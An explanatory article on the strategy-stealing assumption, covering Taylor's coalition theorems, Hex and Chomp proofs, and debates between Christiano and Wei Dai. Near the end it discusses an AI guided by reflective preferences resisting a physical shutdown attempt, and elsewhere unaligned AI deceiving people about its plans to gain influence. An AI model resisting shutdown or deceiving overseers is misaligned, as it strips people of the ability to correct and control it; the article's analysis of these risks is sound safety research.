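# The strategy-stealing assumption and whether aligned AI would preserve human influence

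## What the strategy-stealing assumption claims and how to test it

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that, once AI systems can do most things better than people, people whose AI works faithfully for them can gain influence over the long-run future about as well as an AI that works for itself. They would therefore keep roughly the share of the world's resources that they start with. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the name in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a post dated 16 September 2019. If the assumption holds, developers need only make faithful AI as capable as the unfaithful kind, and humanity would lose only a limited share of its influence to a few rogue systems. If it fails, humans could lose nearly all their influence even if they start with a large lead and have AI that does what they ask.

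### The 99-to-1 case

Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano hopes that humans would end up with at least 99% of the influence. His argument divides the humans into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties should expect a hundredth of the total, which gives the humans 99%. Christiano takes this reasoning from Jessica Taylor, who worked it out for games in which the players divide a fixed total.

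The 99% is an expected value, so it is consistent both with a future in which everybody keeps what they have and with one in which a single party takes everything and the AI has a 1% chance of being that party. The division into groups is only a way to show that humans can do at least this well. Christiano points out that in practice a large majority could simply stop a minority from doing something bad.

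Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wondered in a comment on the post how the world would arrive at 99 to 1. If companies deploy powerful AI without having solved alignment, Shah expects unaligned systems to get most of the resources. The 99 to 1 case fits a world where people have mostly solved alignment, and a few unaligned systems exist anyway through accident or malice.

### What the terms mean

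The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Size is measured in resources, so ten people with a data centre count as a larger group than a thousand people with one computer.

An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want it to do. Christiano gave this definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, first published in April 2018, and meant it to describe the AI's motives. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its employer likes them is still aligned. An aligned AI can therefore be incompetent, so alignment alone does not secure 99% of the influence for its users. The AI also has to be competitive, meaning that it gains influence for its users about as well as an unaligned AI gains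 it for itself.

An unaligned AI pursues aims that people did not choose and would not endorse. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the field's standard example, a system whose goal is a far future with a great many paperclips, while humanity wants human flourishing.

Flexible influence covers resources and power whose use people can decide later, such as money, computing capacity or political standing. The flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. It also narrows the claim to strategies that gain influence. Suppose an AI with a tenth of the world's resources spends them all on making paperclips. Humans have lost that tenth, but they have no reason to match the strategy, because making paperclips does not gain the AI any more influence. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog post on Christiano's idea, argues that the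 strategies to worry about are the ones that increase a party's power, and that others can plausibly use those too.

A party's share is the fraction of all influence over the future that it holds.

### Why Christiano treats it as a default

Christiano concedes that he has no clean argument, but he offers a picture of how the long-run future gets settled. In this picture, the future depends on which outcomes are achievable and how much influence stands behind each set of preferences. The achievable outcomes depend mainly on facts about distant stars that nobody can yet affect. He thinks present decisions change when humans could reach those stars by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. A delay of fifty years in a billion is one part in twenty million. So unless people cause their own extinction, their choices matter mostly by changing how much influence different preferences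 have.

Christiano also expects powerful parties to bargain their way towards efficient outcomes, because any inefficient outcome leaves a change they would all prefer. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments that this amounts to saying coordination is easy in the long run, when it might be hard, especially across cosmic distances. Christiano had already flagged bargaining failures as a reason for doubt.

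Preferences influence the world today largely because the agents who hold them control resources, and gathering resources looks like the easiest strategy to match. If an unaligned AI can run a profitable business, an equally skilled aligned AI can run one the same way and pay the proceeds to its user. Other strategies are harder to copy. A party can get ahead by working with those who share its values, but a rival can match this only if its own values are at least as common, so a minority cannot match a majority. Christiano also imagines a parliament whose obscure rules allow a manoeuvre that happens to favour one set of values and is useless to everyone else. The losers could keep open the option of setting up a different parliament, though he is unsure whether that would be enough.

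He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can act as if it were, and then study the ways it might fail. In a poll in the comments, 23 readers estimated the probability that this conclusion is right. The median answer was 28%, and only four went above 50%. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence against the assumption, but it does show that people familiar with the idea never agreed on it.

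### No one has to copy a rival

The name comes from an older proof in game theory, the strategy-stealing argument, which proves that the second player of certain symmetric games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it. Neither player in that proof watches the other. Christiano likewise means that an aligned AI uses whatever procedure an unaligned AI used to find its plan, not that it observes the unaligned AI and imitates it. Wei Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a less misleading name than "stealing", which implies espionage.

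*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes a hypothetical hedge fund with a million dollars that mistakenly gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund splits the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 each, and each one copies the competitor's methods. If the plan depends on copying, the competitor can defeat it by keeping its methods secret. Secrecy does much less damage on Christiano's version, provided that the nine funds have analysts good enough to work out something equally profitable.

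A lack of ability is harder to overcome. In the same post's example, a person may know that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, searches through huge numbers of possible moves, but still be unable to do the search themselves. They need a similarly powerful machine that will help them, which is why the assumption depends so heavily on alignment.

Wei Dai also pointed out that an AI serving people who are undecided about their goals cannot follow literally the same procedure as an unaligned AI, because unlike the unaligned AI, it has no definite goal to plan towards. Christiano agreed, but replied that the assumption is precisely that good plans for a particular long-term goal translate into good plans for acquiring flexible influence. He argued that even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals, so it should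 do at least that well. The assumption therefore requires both that an equally good strategy exists and that the humans' AI can find it.

### Human values without human workers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. This distinction helps explain how humans could keep pace with machines that outperform them at almost every job. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children, the parent's care directs the guard's labour and the children are what the parent values, so only the guard has to be good at fighting off intruders.

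Carlsmith expects that, at the limits of technology, a biological human will almost never be the most efficient worker for a task, so keeping humans central to the economy would require severe restrictions on competition. Human values could still survive without such restrictions. Each person might have an AI that earns money and provides protection, then hands over the resources for that person to use as they please. The human share of influence need not fall at all in that case, even though human workers could not compete with AIs.

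Carlsmith regards this picture as alien and open to question in many ways, and it does assume a cleaner separation than exists in real people. Christiano notes that humans both store their values and are among the things they value. An AI working for a person has to keep that person alive and free from manipulation while it competes, which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips doesn't have to do.

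### Losing once and losing every year

Whether a given disadvantage matters depends a good deal on whether it strikes once or keeps operating. Let H and A stand for the influence of humans and of unaligned AI, and suppose that each year human influence grows by a factor h and AI influence by a factor a. After t years the ratio between them is

H(t) / A(t) = [H(0) / A(0)] × (h / a)^t

and the human share is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio.

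When h equals a, the ratio stays constant, so a 99-to-1 world remains 99 to 1 however fast both sides grow. This is the result the strategy-stealing assumption implies. If a disaster destroys half of everything humans hold, the ratio drops to 49.5 to 1 and the human share falls from 99% to about 98%. If the AI captures that half instead, the human share falls to 49.5%. In both cases, the share then stays constant as long as growth rates remain equal.

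If one side keeps growing faster, the other side's share has no such floor. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares an investor who doubles their money every year with one who triples it, and concludes that the faster grower ends up with practically all the wealth. If the AI triples its wealth each year in the 99-to-1 world while humans double theirs, the ratio of human to AI wealth shrinks by a third every year. Humans hold 93% after five years and 63% after ten. The two sides are equal after about 11 years, when 1.5^t reaches 99, and humans hold only 3% after twenty. Even starting at 999 to 1 would delay the crossing by less than six years.

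Real gaps in growth rates may be much smaller. If human influence grows by 2% a year and AI influence by 3%, AI influence takes about 470 years to overtake human influence, which is slow by political standards but quick compared with the future Christiano has in mind. Gaps may also close. If human influence doubles each year while AI influence triples, but both grow equally after three years, humans would keep nearly 97% for good, so a temporary lag has much the same effect as a single loss. The formula also assumes constant growth rates, but real rates will vary, and growth must end once there is nothing left to acquire. The division of influence then stays fixed at whatever ratio it has reached.

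### The tests to run

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and he considers alignment itself the most important. In a comment on the list, Lukas Finnveden sorted nine of them into groups. Each group corresponds to a premise of the argument from 99 equal parties, so the groups can be used to test whether the strategy-stealing assumption holds for a particular AI in a particular world.

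One test is whether some goals make influence easier to gather. If engineers can build AI to pursue goals that are easy to check but not subtler ones, for example, the hundred parties are no longer symmetrical. Another test is whether the game is zero-sum, so that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Taylor's argument needs a zero-sum game, so it fails when a party can threaten to destroy what everyone is competing for. A third test is whether people want only long-run influence. They also want to stay alive, talk to one another and enjoy the present, and a rival without those wants can take advantage of that.

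Some failures bear on more than one test. Human fragility affects what people want, since they want to live, and it also makes it harder for them to gather influence, since someone has to survive to decide how to use the resources. Finnveden's groups leave out two issues that Christiano discusses. The first is that values change between human generations, which worries him less because he is inclined to trust his successors. The second is the possibility that much of humanity's influence runs through simulated civilisations, which he does not think breaks the assumption in any obvious way.

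| Test | Failure, with Christiano's number | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Do some goals gain influence more easily? | 1. AI alignment | Developers can build capable AI but cannot make it serve people. |
| Do some goals gain influence more easily? | 3. Other alignment problems | Institutions that chase easily measured goals outgrow those with subtler ones. |
| Do some goals gain influence more easily? | 9. Short-term unity and coordination | AI systems with explicit aims form one efficient coalition while humans stay divided. |
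| Easier goals, and other wants | 4. Human fragility | An AI threatens human lives or the ecosystems that people need. |
| Easier goals, and other wants | 5. Persuasion as fragility | A rival changes what a person wants, and the person's AI follows. |
| Easier goals, and other wants | 6. Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies win converts more easily than complex values do. |
| Is the game zero-sum? | 7. Value-sensitive bargaining | A small minority demands an even split and threatens to destroy the world otherwise. |
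| Is the game zero-sum? | 8. Recklessness | A party that does not mind catastrophe takes profitable risks that others refuse. |
| Do people want things other than influence? | 11. Other preferences | Humans spend on the present or reject ruthless methods while the AI does neither. |
| Outside the groups | 2. Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things from their ancestors. |
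| Outside the groups | 10. Simulations | Influence over simulated civilisations changes the best strategy in unknown ways. |

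## The game-theory proofs and what they require

Jessica Taylor's theorem about coalitions proves the 99-to-1 argument, but only for a simplified game. Strategy stealing gets its name from an older proof about board games in which two players take turns. Both proofs rely on symmetry but use it differently, and the differences matter for judging whether either applies to AI.

### The classical argument for Hex

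Hex is a two-player game on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. Red and Blue take turns claiming hexagons. Red wins by connecting the top of the board to the bottom with an unbroken path, and Blue wins by connecting the left side to the right. Hex has no draws, because a full board always contains a winning path for exactly one player. The only way to block an opponent completely is to build a path of one's own.

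Around 1949 John Nash, one of the founders of game theory, proved that the first player can always win. The argument goes as follows:

1. One of the two players must have a winning strategy. Franks (2017), in *Combinatorial Games*, a set of lecture notes, proves this by drawing a tree of every possible game and working backwards from the final positions. The player to move can win from a position if at least one move leads to a position that they win. Otherwise the opponent can win. The labels eventually reach the empty board.
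2. Suppose that the second player has the winning strategy.
3. The first player claims any hexagon, then ignores it and plays as though they were the second player, following the winning strategy.
4. If the strategy calls for the hexagon they are ignoring, they claim some other hexagon and ignore that one instead.
5. An extra hexagon can only help its owner, so the first player wins. But both players cannot win, so the second player never had a winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

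Franks states two conditions that a two-player game must satisfy. The starting position must be symmetric, meaning that any strategy open to one player is open to the other. An extra move must also never hurt, so a player who can win from some position can still win after making an additional move. Where draws are possible, as in noughts and crosses, the proof shows only that the second player cannot force a win.

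Another version of the proof does not use the spare hexagon. If the second player can win, whoever moves first on an empty board loses. After Red's opening move, Blue moves on a board that is empty except for one red hexagon. Blue would have lost by moving first on the empty board but wins here, so the red hexagon must have hurt Red. This contradicts the condition that an extra move never hurts.

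### Chomp

The game of Chomp offers another way to steal a strategy. Two players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose top right square is poisonous. On each turn a player picks a square and eats it, along with every remaining square that is no higher and no further right. Whoever eats the poison loses.

Suppose the first player eats only the bottom left square. If the second player has no winning reply, the first player wins. If the second player does have one, that reply eats a rectangle that includes the bottom left corner, so it leaves the same bar as if the first player had opened with that bite. The first player could therefore have won by opening with it. Either way, the first player can win on any bar with more than one square.

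On a three-by-three bar, nibbling only the corner opposite the poison is a mistake. The second player replies by picking the middle square, which leaves only the top row and the right-hand column, joined at the poison. The second player then answers every bite with the same bite on the other arm, until the first player has only the poison left to eat. The first player should have opened with the middle square. An extra move can therefore hurt in Chomp, but the proof still works because the winning reply leaves the same position as if the nibble had never happened.

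### Knowing that a strategy exists

For most boards, neither proof shows what the winning move is. Nash's argument covers Hex boards of every size, but researchers needed decades to find winning strategies for quite small ones. By 2013 Jakub Pawlewicz and Ryan Hayward had solved every opening on the nine-by-nine board, which is smaller than the traditional eleven-by-eleven board.

*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) investigates whether this difficulty is inherent. It begins by taking any two-player game without draws and letting the first player choose which side to play. The first player can always win this new game, because one of the two sides has a winning strategy. But choosing correctly requires working out which side wins the original game, which may be extremely hard.

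That game is rather artificial, so Bodwin and Grossman also studied two natural families of games, one including Hex and the other Chomp. They proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard in both families. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and most computer scientists believe the hardest of them can't be solved quickly. The result applies to each family as a whole, so Hex itself might still have a simple winning strategy from the empty board.

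The same gap matters for AI, since a proof that humans have an equally good strategy would help little if only the unaligned AI could find that strategy.

### Why the argument fails for Go and chess

In Go a player may pass, so on an empty board with equal scores, the first player could steal the second player's winning strategy by passing. But since the 1930s, the second player has usually received compensation points called komi. A first player who passes takes the second player's place in the order of play but does not get the points, so a strategy that wins with komi may lose without it.

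Chess fails the other condition because players cannot pass, and in some positions, called zugzwang, having to move is a disadvantage. For example, a player might have to move a rook away from the king it protects. The first player therefore cannot assume that an arbitrary move does no harm.

Claude Shannon pointed out in 1950 that if chess allowed passing, the argument would prove that White can get at least a draw. If White had a winning first move, White would play it. If not, White would pass, and Black would face the same symmetrical position with no winning move either.

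### Taylor's game

Competition over the future may involve many parties acting at once, and each may end up with part of the total. Taylor's theorem, unlike the classical proof, covers this kind of contest.

Taylor's game has n players, who simultaneously choose from the same list of actions. The outcome may also depend on a fact about the world, x, that the players don't know. In an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, Taylor used the example of people buying solar panels before they know what colour the sun will turn. Each player i then receives a share of the total, s_i(x, a_1, …, a_n), where a_j is player j's action.

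The game is unit-sum if no share is negative and the shares always add up to one. It is symmetric if the rules take no account of who is who: when two players trade actions, they also trade shares, and nobody else's share changes. For players 1 and 2, this means that

s_1(x, a, b, …) = s_2(x, b, a, …)

with the other players' actions the same on both sides.

Taylor wrote the condition slightly differently, as s_i(x, a_1, …, a_n) = s_p(i)(x, a_p(1), …, a_p(n)) for every reordering p of the players. This version can match players with the wrong actions. If p sends player 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, the formula compares player 1 using action a_1 with player 2 using action a_3. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin made the same mistake in 1986. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, proved that with three or more players, the mistaken condition forces everyone's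 payoffs to be equal. In a unit-sum game, each player would then get 1/n whatever they did, and coalitions would have nothing to gain. Defining symmetry by swapping two players at a time avoids the problem, and Taylor's proofs still hold.

A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is a probability distribution over combined choices, so its members can coordinate even when they act at random.

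### The proof for large coalitions

Taylor's Theorem 2 concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. If the coalition knows the other players' policies, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected total, whatever x turns out to be.

For the proof, everyone outside the coalition counts as a single rival with r players. The rival has at most 1/k of all the players, so the coalition has at least (k − 1) × r players.

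1. The coalition forms k − 1 teams of r players each. Any players left over can do what they like.
2. Each team draws its actions at random from the rival's own policy, independently of the rival and of the other teams.
3. Every team is now in the same position as the rival. If a team and the rival traded places, player by player, the odds would stay the same, so each team expects the same share as the rival. Call this share e.
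4. The rival and the k − 1 teams together expect k × e. All the shares add up to one, and the left-over players cannot get less than zero, so k × e is at most one.
5. The rival therefore expects at most 1/k, which leaves the coalition with at least (k − 1)/k.

The left-over players resemble the spare hexagon in Hex. They are harmless because no share can fall below zero.

How close the guarantee comes to the coalition's actual size depends on how neatly it divides into teams:

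| Coalition | Rival | Teams the size of the rival | Players left over | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | none | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | none | 90% |
| 75% | 25% | 3 | none | 75% |
| 70% | 30% | 2 | 10% | 66.7% |
| 60% | 40% | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 51% | 49% | 1 | 2% | 50% |

There are always fewer left-over players than rival players, so a small rival cannot exploit them much. If the rival has about 1% of the players, the coalition loses at most about a hundredth of a percentage point from uneven division.

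A little asymmetry weakens this result only slightly, whereas komi invalidates the classical argument. Suppose the rival expects c times as much as a team of the same size using the same policy. Each team then expects e/c, and the same addition shows that the coalition gets at least (k − 1)/(k − 1 + c). With 99% of the players, the coalition gets 98% against a rival twice as effective as its own teams and 91% against one ten times as effective. Its share drops to half only when the rival is 99 times as effective. However, c is a ratio between final shares, and a modest advantage in yearly growth can compound into a ratio of 99.

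### Whether the coalition has to know its rival's policy

In Theorem 2, the coalition knows its rival's policy and copies it, whereas Christiano's version of strategy stealing doesn't require anyone to observe anyone else. John von Neumann's older minimax theorem partly closes this gap. It covers finite games in which two sides divide a fixed total. If one side can always secure some amount by responding to the other's policy, it can also secure that amount, on average, with a single randomised policy chosen in advance. So if everybody agrees on how likely each value of x is, the coalition has a policy that gives it the same guarantee without any information about its rival. But it has to work out that policy for itself, which brings back the problem that a strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it.

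Copying is more useful when people disagree about x. If a rival has correctly guessed what kind of technology will matter in fifty years, its policy reflects that guess, and a coalition that copies the policy benefits too. Taylor was interested in the theorem because it shows how an aligned AI could remain competitive without good judgement about hard questions, as long as it could tell what its rivals were betting on.

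### Minorities have no such guarantee

Taylor's Theorem 1 shows that for any number of players and any tiny amount, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which a majority can leave the minority with only that amount.

In Taylor's example, every player names a number, and those who named the most popular number split the total equally. Suppose there are 100 players and 1,000 numbers to choose from. A coalition of 51 secretly picks a number at random, and all its members name it. Each of the other 49 has one chance in 1,000 of naming the same number, and would then split the total with at least 51 others. Although the rules treat every player alike, the 49 together expect less than 0.1% of the total.

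Symmetry therefore protects humans only while they are the larger party. If unaligned AI systems held 51% of the resources and acted together, neither theorem would guarantee humans any particular share. This limitation is serious in the scenario Rohin Shah raised, where unaligned systems get most of the resources.

The majority in this game must keep its number secret. If the other 49 players learned it, they could all name it too and collect 49% of the total. Taylor thought that a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so it is doubtful that a large coalition could keep such a secret. Theorem 2 is less vulnerable to this problem because coalition members need to share secrets only within teams the size of the rival, and the rival can presumably keep secrets within a group that large. The proof still requires the rival to act without seeing what the teams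 have drawn.

### Two players who beat three

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, at first thought Theorem 2 amounted to little more than the claim that a majority cannot lose a symmetric zero-sum game. He then found a game in which a majority does lose.

In a version that a commenter simplified, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. Two of the players form a coalition, and one chooses red while the other chooses blue. The other three also form a coalition, and they have two kinds of reply:

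- They can all choose the same colour, say blue. Four blue players then pay a dollar each to the single red player. The pair gains four dollars and pays one, so it is three dollars up, and the three are three dollars down.
- They can split, say with two choosing blue and one choosing red. Three blue players then pay a dollar each, and the two red players get $1.50 each. The pair gains 50 cents overall, and the three lose 50 cents.

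The three lose either way, even if they see the pair's choices before making their own.

Adding a dollar to each player's result and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game. At best, the three finish with (3 − 0.5)/5, which is half the total. Theorem 2 guarantees 60% of the players this same 50%, so no stronger guarantee is possible for a coalition of that size. The three fall short of 60% because two of them can copy the other pair and do just as well, but the third always lands in the larger group and gets nothing.

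Armstrong extended the game to any number of colours, with the least popular colours winning, and showed that the bound is tight in general. Suppose there are 100 colours and each of the 100 players in a rival coalition chooses a different one. A coalition of 199, almost two thirds of the players, can get only half the total, but with one more member it can get two thirds.

In these games, a coalition does worse when it has members left over, but this need not be true of other symmetric games. Even in the two-colour game, four players facing three can choose two of each colour and guarantee themselves at least two thirds of the total, which is more than their share of the players. Theorem 2 gives the worst case, which is very close to proportional for a party with 99% of the players.

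A coalition also has to stay together to collect its share. In the five-player game, two of the coalition's three members could form their own pair. Each pair would then gain 50 cents, and the player left out would lose a dollar.

### From the game to the world

Critics have complained that people often cite the strategy-stealing assumption as though it were a theorem. Taylor's theorem is about the game, and the assumption is that the world resembles the game closely enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold there too.

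Taylor identified one important difference between the game and the world. In the game, all players choose from the same list of actions, but in the world, the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation. A company that owns a port might grow by enlarging it, but a rival without a port cannot. Taylor suggested treating each action as a general method for turning one's situation into a plan for gathering resources, so that both companies could follow the method "find your scarcest asset and expand it". But someone watching the port grow would see only the construction and would have to infer the method. Taylor thought it was unclear how to do this and left the question open.

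A later essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, concluded that the theorems do not give Christiano's model particularly strong support. Its author objected that Theorem 2 applies only to coalitions above a certain size and assumes they know what the others will do. The size requirement is met in a 99-to-1 world, but the knowledge requirement is more serious because an unaligned AI may deceive people about its plans. The author also thought that a far more intelligent AI might have options that no group of humans has, which would break the symmetry. An aligned AI of equal ability would largely solve the problems of deception and unequal options. But the theorem cannot show that anyone will be able to build one, which is a large part of the goal of alignment research.

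### What to check

To apply Theorem 2 to a particular AI in a particular world, someone would need to establish four things:

- The contest is roughly symmetric. People with aligned AI should get about as much out of a strategy as an unaligned AI with the same resources would. Timing counts as well, because the players in Taylor's game all act at once. One commenter on Christiano's post described a gunfighter who decides to copy his opponent's strategy of shooting first, and is already dying when he does so.
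- The total is fixed. If a party can destroy part of what everyone is competing for, groups that copy it will still get equal shares of whatever is left, but there may be little left to share, and people may be unwilling to copy a threat.
- The humans' AI knows its rival's policy or can work out one that is equally good. Evidence that the AI is as capable as its rival at planning would help here, even if the rival's plans stay secret.
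- The humans can divide into groups that each have what the rival has. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources, all of it in advanced computer chips, and humans own enough chips to equip only 20 groups of that size. Their farms and houses then count as left-over players. The value of k is 21, and the guarantee falls from 99% to 20/21, or about 95%.

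## Gathering resources for people who have not decided what they want

In Taylor's game every player wants only a bigger share. Real people are harder to serve, because few of them know what they would do with a share of the far future. An AI working for them can't wait until they find out, since its rivals will be gathering resources in the meantime. Christiano argues that the AI should put its user in a good position to influence the world and ask for instructions later. He thinks this is much better than having the AI estimate what the user values and pursue the estimate.

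Suppose an AI manages a fortune for someone who enjoys opera. If it concludes that its user wants as many opera houses as possible and starts building them, it could spend the whole fortune on something the user doesn't want. If it instead buys land, computers and shares in companies, the user can still sell them in fifty years and spend the money on opera houses or anything else.

Wei Dai objected that people might have to make some highly consequential choices early, meaning before they have done much computing, regardless of how much time has passed. Another commenter replied that this mainly concerns bargaining with distant civilisations, and that an AI can work out better cooling for its computers in the meantime without harm.

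### Comparing AIs that have different aims

Christiano's blog post *Scalable AI control* defines the control problem as a gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values. Under the heading "Hard values, easy values", he admits a difficulty with this definition, which is that human values may be harder to realise. Creating a world of free and happy people takes more work than making a heap of paperclips, so even a perfectly faithful AI could look worse than a paperclip maker, and no engineer could close the gap.

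He avoids this problem by comparing AIs only on subgoals that are useful for many different values. The faithful AI and the paperclip maker both need money, energy and security, so we can compare how well they get these. Researchers call these convergent instrumental subgoals because agents with different goals converge on them as means.

The post also describes an AI that learns from a reward button, which its user presses when satisfied. If the AI is a world-class party planner, the user can't judge its plans well, so it learns to produce plans that look good to the user. If its own income depended on parties, it would apply its full ability to making them profitable. Anyone can measure, in money, the difference between what it earns for the user and what it could earn for itself.

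Christiano thought closing the gap only for shared subgoals would still be pretty good news. Most of the catastrophes he had in mind happen because AI fails to pursue these subgoals effectively on people's behalf.

### Green panels and blue panels

Even shared subgoals overlap only in part, because power has more than one dimension. Taylor's *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* gives an example in which the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree irreconcilably about which. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light, and others buy panels that absorb blue. No single measure of power can rank the buyers, because how much power each has depends on which color the sun turns.

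An AI whose user has no opinion can copy the market. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green light, it spends 60% of its user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue. Suppose everyone else buys 570 green panels and 380 blue ones, and the user can afford 50. All panels cost the same, and a panel of the wrong colour produces nothing.

| The user buys | Share of energy under a green sun | Share of energy under a blue sun |
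|---|---|---|
| 30 green and 20 blue | 5% | 5% |
| 50 green | 8.1% | 0% |
| 50 blue | 0% | 11.6% |

Matching the market gives a user 5% whatever happens, but someone who rightly puts the chance of a green sun at 90% could expect 7.3% by buying only green panels. By matching the market, they would give up nearly a third of what they could expect. Buying only green panels does better on average than matching only if the chance of a green sun is above about 62%. Taylor concedes that matching is worse than acting on well-defined beliefs, but points out that it leaves the undecided user no worse off than before.

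An AI can also match the bets of a single benchmark rival, much as the coalition copies its rival's policy in Theorem 2. Taylor extends the idea to how heavily the rival weighs the near future against the distant one, and to which parts of the universe it wants to settle. But matching a rival protects the user only against that rival. If the rival spends 90% on green panels and the sun turns blue, the user keeps up with the rival, but both fall behind everyone else.

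Copying an unaligned AI's strategy can also waste resources that people will later want. Dai imagined an unaligned AI that gets resources only it needs by using up resources that humans need. An AI that matched it would use up the same resources, and its users would discover their real goals too late. Christiano had meant matching to be temporary. He expected people to move to better-founded beliefs, perhaps within a thousand years, before they reach most of the universe's resources. That would limit the damage to whatever they had used up by then.

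Dai also described a way to exploit an AI that matches its rivals' beliefs. A hostile AI looks for a claim that the user's AI can't check with its user and that, if true, would make the hostile AI likely to win a future war. It then acts as though the claim is probable and waits for the user's AI to do the same. Finally, it offers a harsh settlement, which the user's AI accepts because it now expects to lose. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the example, but thought it relevant that his aligned AI doesn't copy its rivals. An AI that plans for itself would avoid the trap, but it needs the good judgement that Taylor's method was meant to make unnecessary.

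### Wei Dai's chess player

An AI that takes instructions from a person may overlook resources that the person doesn't realise are valuable. Dai raised this problem with Christiano, giving the examples of a strategic location, a reputation and a technology that takes decades to develop. Dai couldn't see how an AI that relies on its user to decide what is worth having would compete with an unaligned AI with superhuman long-term planning.

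Christiano replied that if a user understands this argument and expects their rivals' resources to be more useful than what their own AI is gathering, then by the user's own judgment the AI would do better to gather what the rivals are gathering.

Dai responded with an analogy to chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program can know that it is getting into better positions and still have no idea what to do about it. Their only hope is to let a program of their own choose every move, ignoring their ideas about how to win. Dai saw a basic conflict here between competitiveness and corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI, shut it down, and stay informed and in control. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, especially when unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes.

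Christiano thought Dai had the wrong kind of instruction in mind. He meant something closer to "make me money and keep me in control of it" than to "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". An instruction to acquire flexible influence that the user can direct later would be better still. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier posts had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a particular bug. To Dai, Christiano seemed to treat "short-term preferences" as narrow whenever he argued that the AI would be safe, and as broad whenever he argued that it would be competitive.

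Christiano replied that the narrow designs are steps in training, and that he never intended them to exceed the abilities of their overseers. The AI that people end up using would learn from an even smarter AI, which would value resources based on everything that unaligned AIs know about them. He also said that the preferences that count are preferences on reflection, meaning what a person would want after thinking longer, with better information and without manipulation. Even the wish to stay in control has to be understood this way, because users often can't tell whether they are in control. They want to actually be in control, just as they want resources that are actually useful, including those they wouldn't recognise as useful.

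One commenter worried that an AI serving short-term preferences would feed people sweets, since on reflection people do like the taste. Christiano explained that he meant preferences about what happens in the near future to a person's control, knowledge and resources, which people judge partly by their later consequences. An AI serving those preferences would therefore take into account a person's wish to be healthy in ten years.

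This deals with the planning part of the chess example. The player can tell a program to win, keep the right to stop the game, and never suggest a move. Dai distinguished understanding a plan from evaluating it. An AI limited to plans its user can understand could never match a superhuman strategy, but a user with help from other AIs might be able to check that a plan is good without understanding why it works.

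The off switch is a harder case. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had defined a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. Dai noticed that an AI guided by its user's preferences on reflection might conclude that the user would want it to keep running, and might then resist someone physically trying to shut it down. Christiano accepted that whether his kind of AI is corrigible depends on what people would want on reflection. He added that developers may want to enforce corrigibility anyway, in case the AI is wrong. But a user can also press the off switch at the wrong moment, so enforcing corrigibility brings back some of the disadvantage that Dai began with.

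Dai also said the AI would have to learn correctly how its user would want to reflect and whose reflection it should predict. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and called a failure to do so the main way his plan is likely to go wrong. His answer therefore means that users don't need to be good planners, but alignment has to achieve more.

### Conceiving a strategy and carrying it out

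Dai's chess player can't conceive of the winning moves, while someone who knows how AlphaGo searches still can't carry out the search. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats these as separate obstacles, but points out that knowing a strategy in more detail can partly make up for a lack of ability. Suppose a hedge fund with no engineers learns that a competitor makes its money by training a machine learning model on past prices. The fund can't use this information alone, but with the competitor's exact code and data, it could run the same program without understanding it.

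People without a capable aligned AI depend on this kind of detail, and the post suggests they could get it through interpretability research, which studies how AI systems arrive at their outputs. It also recommends copying ways of thinking, not just actions. People can't copy an AI's plan to kill everyone, because it might increase the AI's power but would not increase humanity's. They might still be able to use the kind of reasoning that produced the plan for something else, though it is far from certain that this would gain them as much.

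### Does power help with almost any aim?

Flexible influence is worth gathering only if it will serve whatever people eventually decide they want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined a closely related claim by imagining an agent that always maximises its expected success and whose aims come from a random draw. The draw favours no outcome over any other. The agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. Tarsney proved several results, which depend on what "wider" means:

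- If one situation offers everything that the other does and something extra, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If the extra options extend the range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability one. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing capacity roughly fit this description, because they improve an agent's chances whatever it is trying to do.
- If the two situations involve different outcomes, but one range would comfortably contain the other once the outcomes swapped labels, the agent is again more likely than not to choose the wider one.

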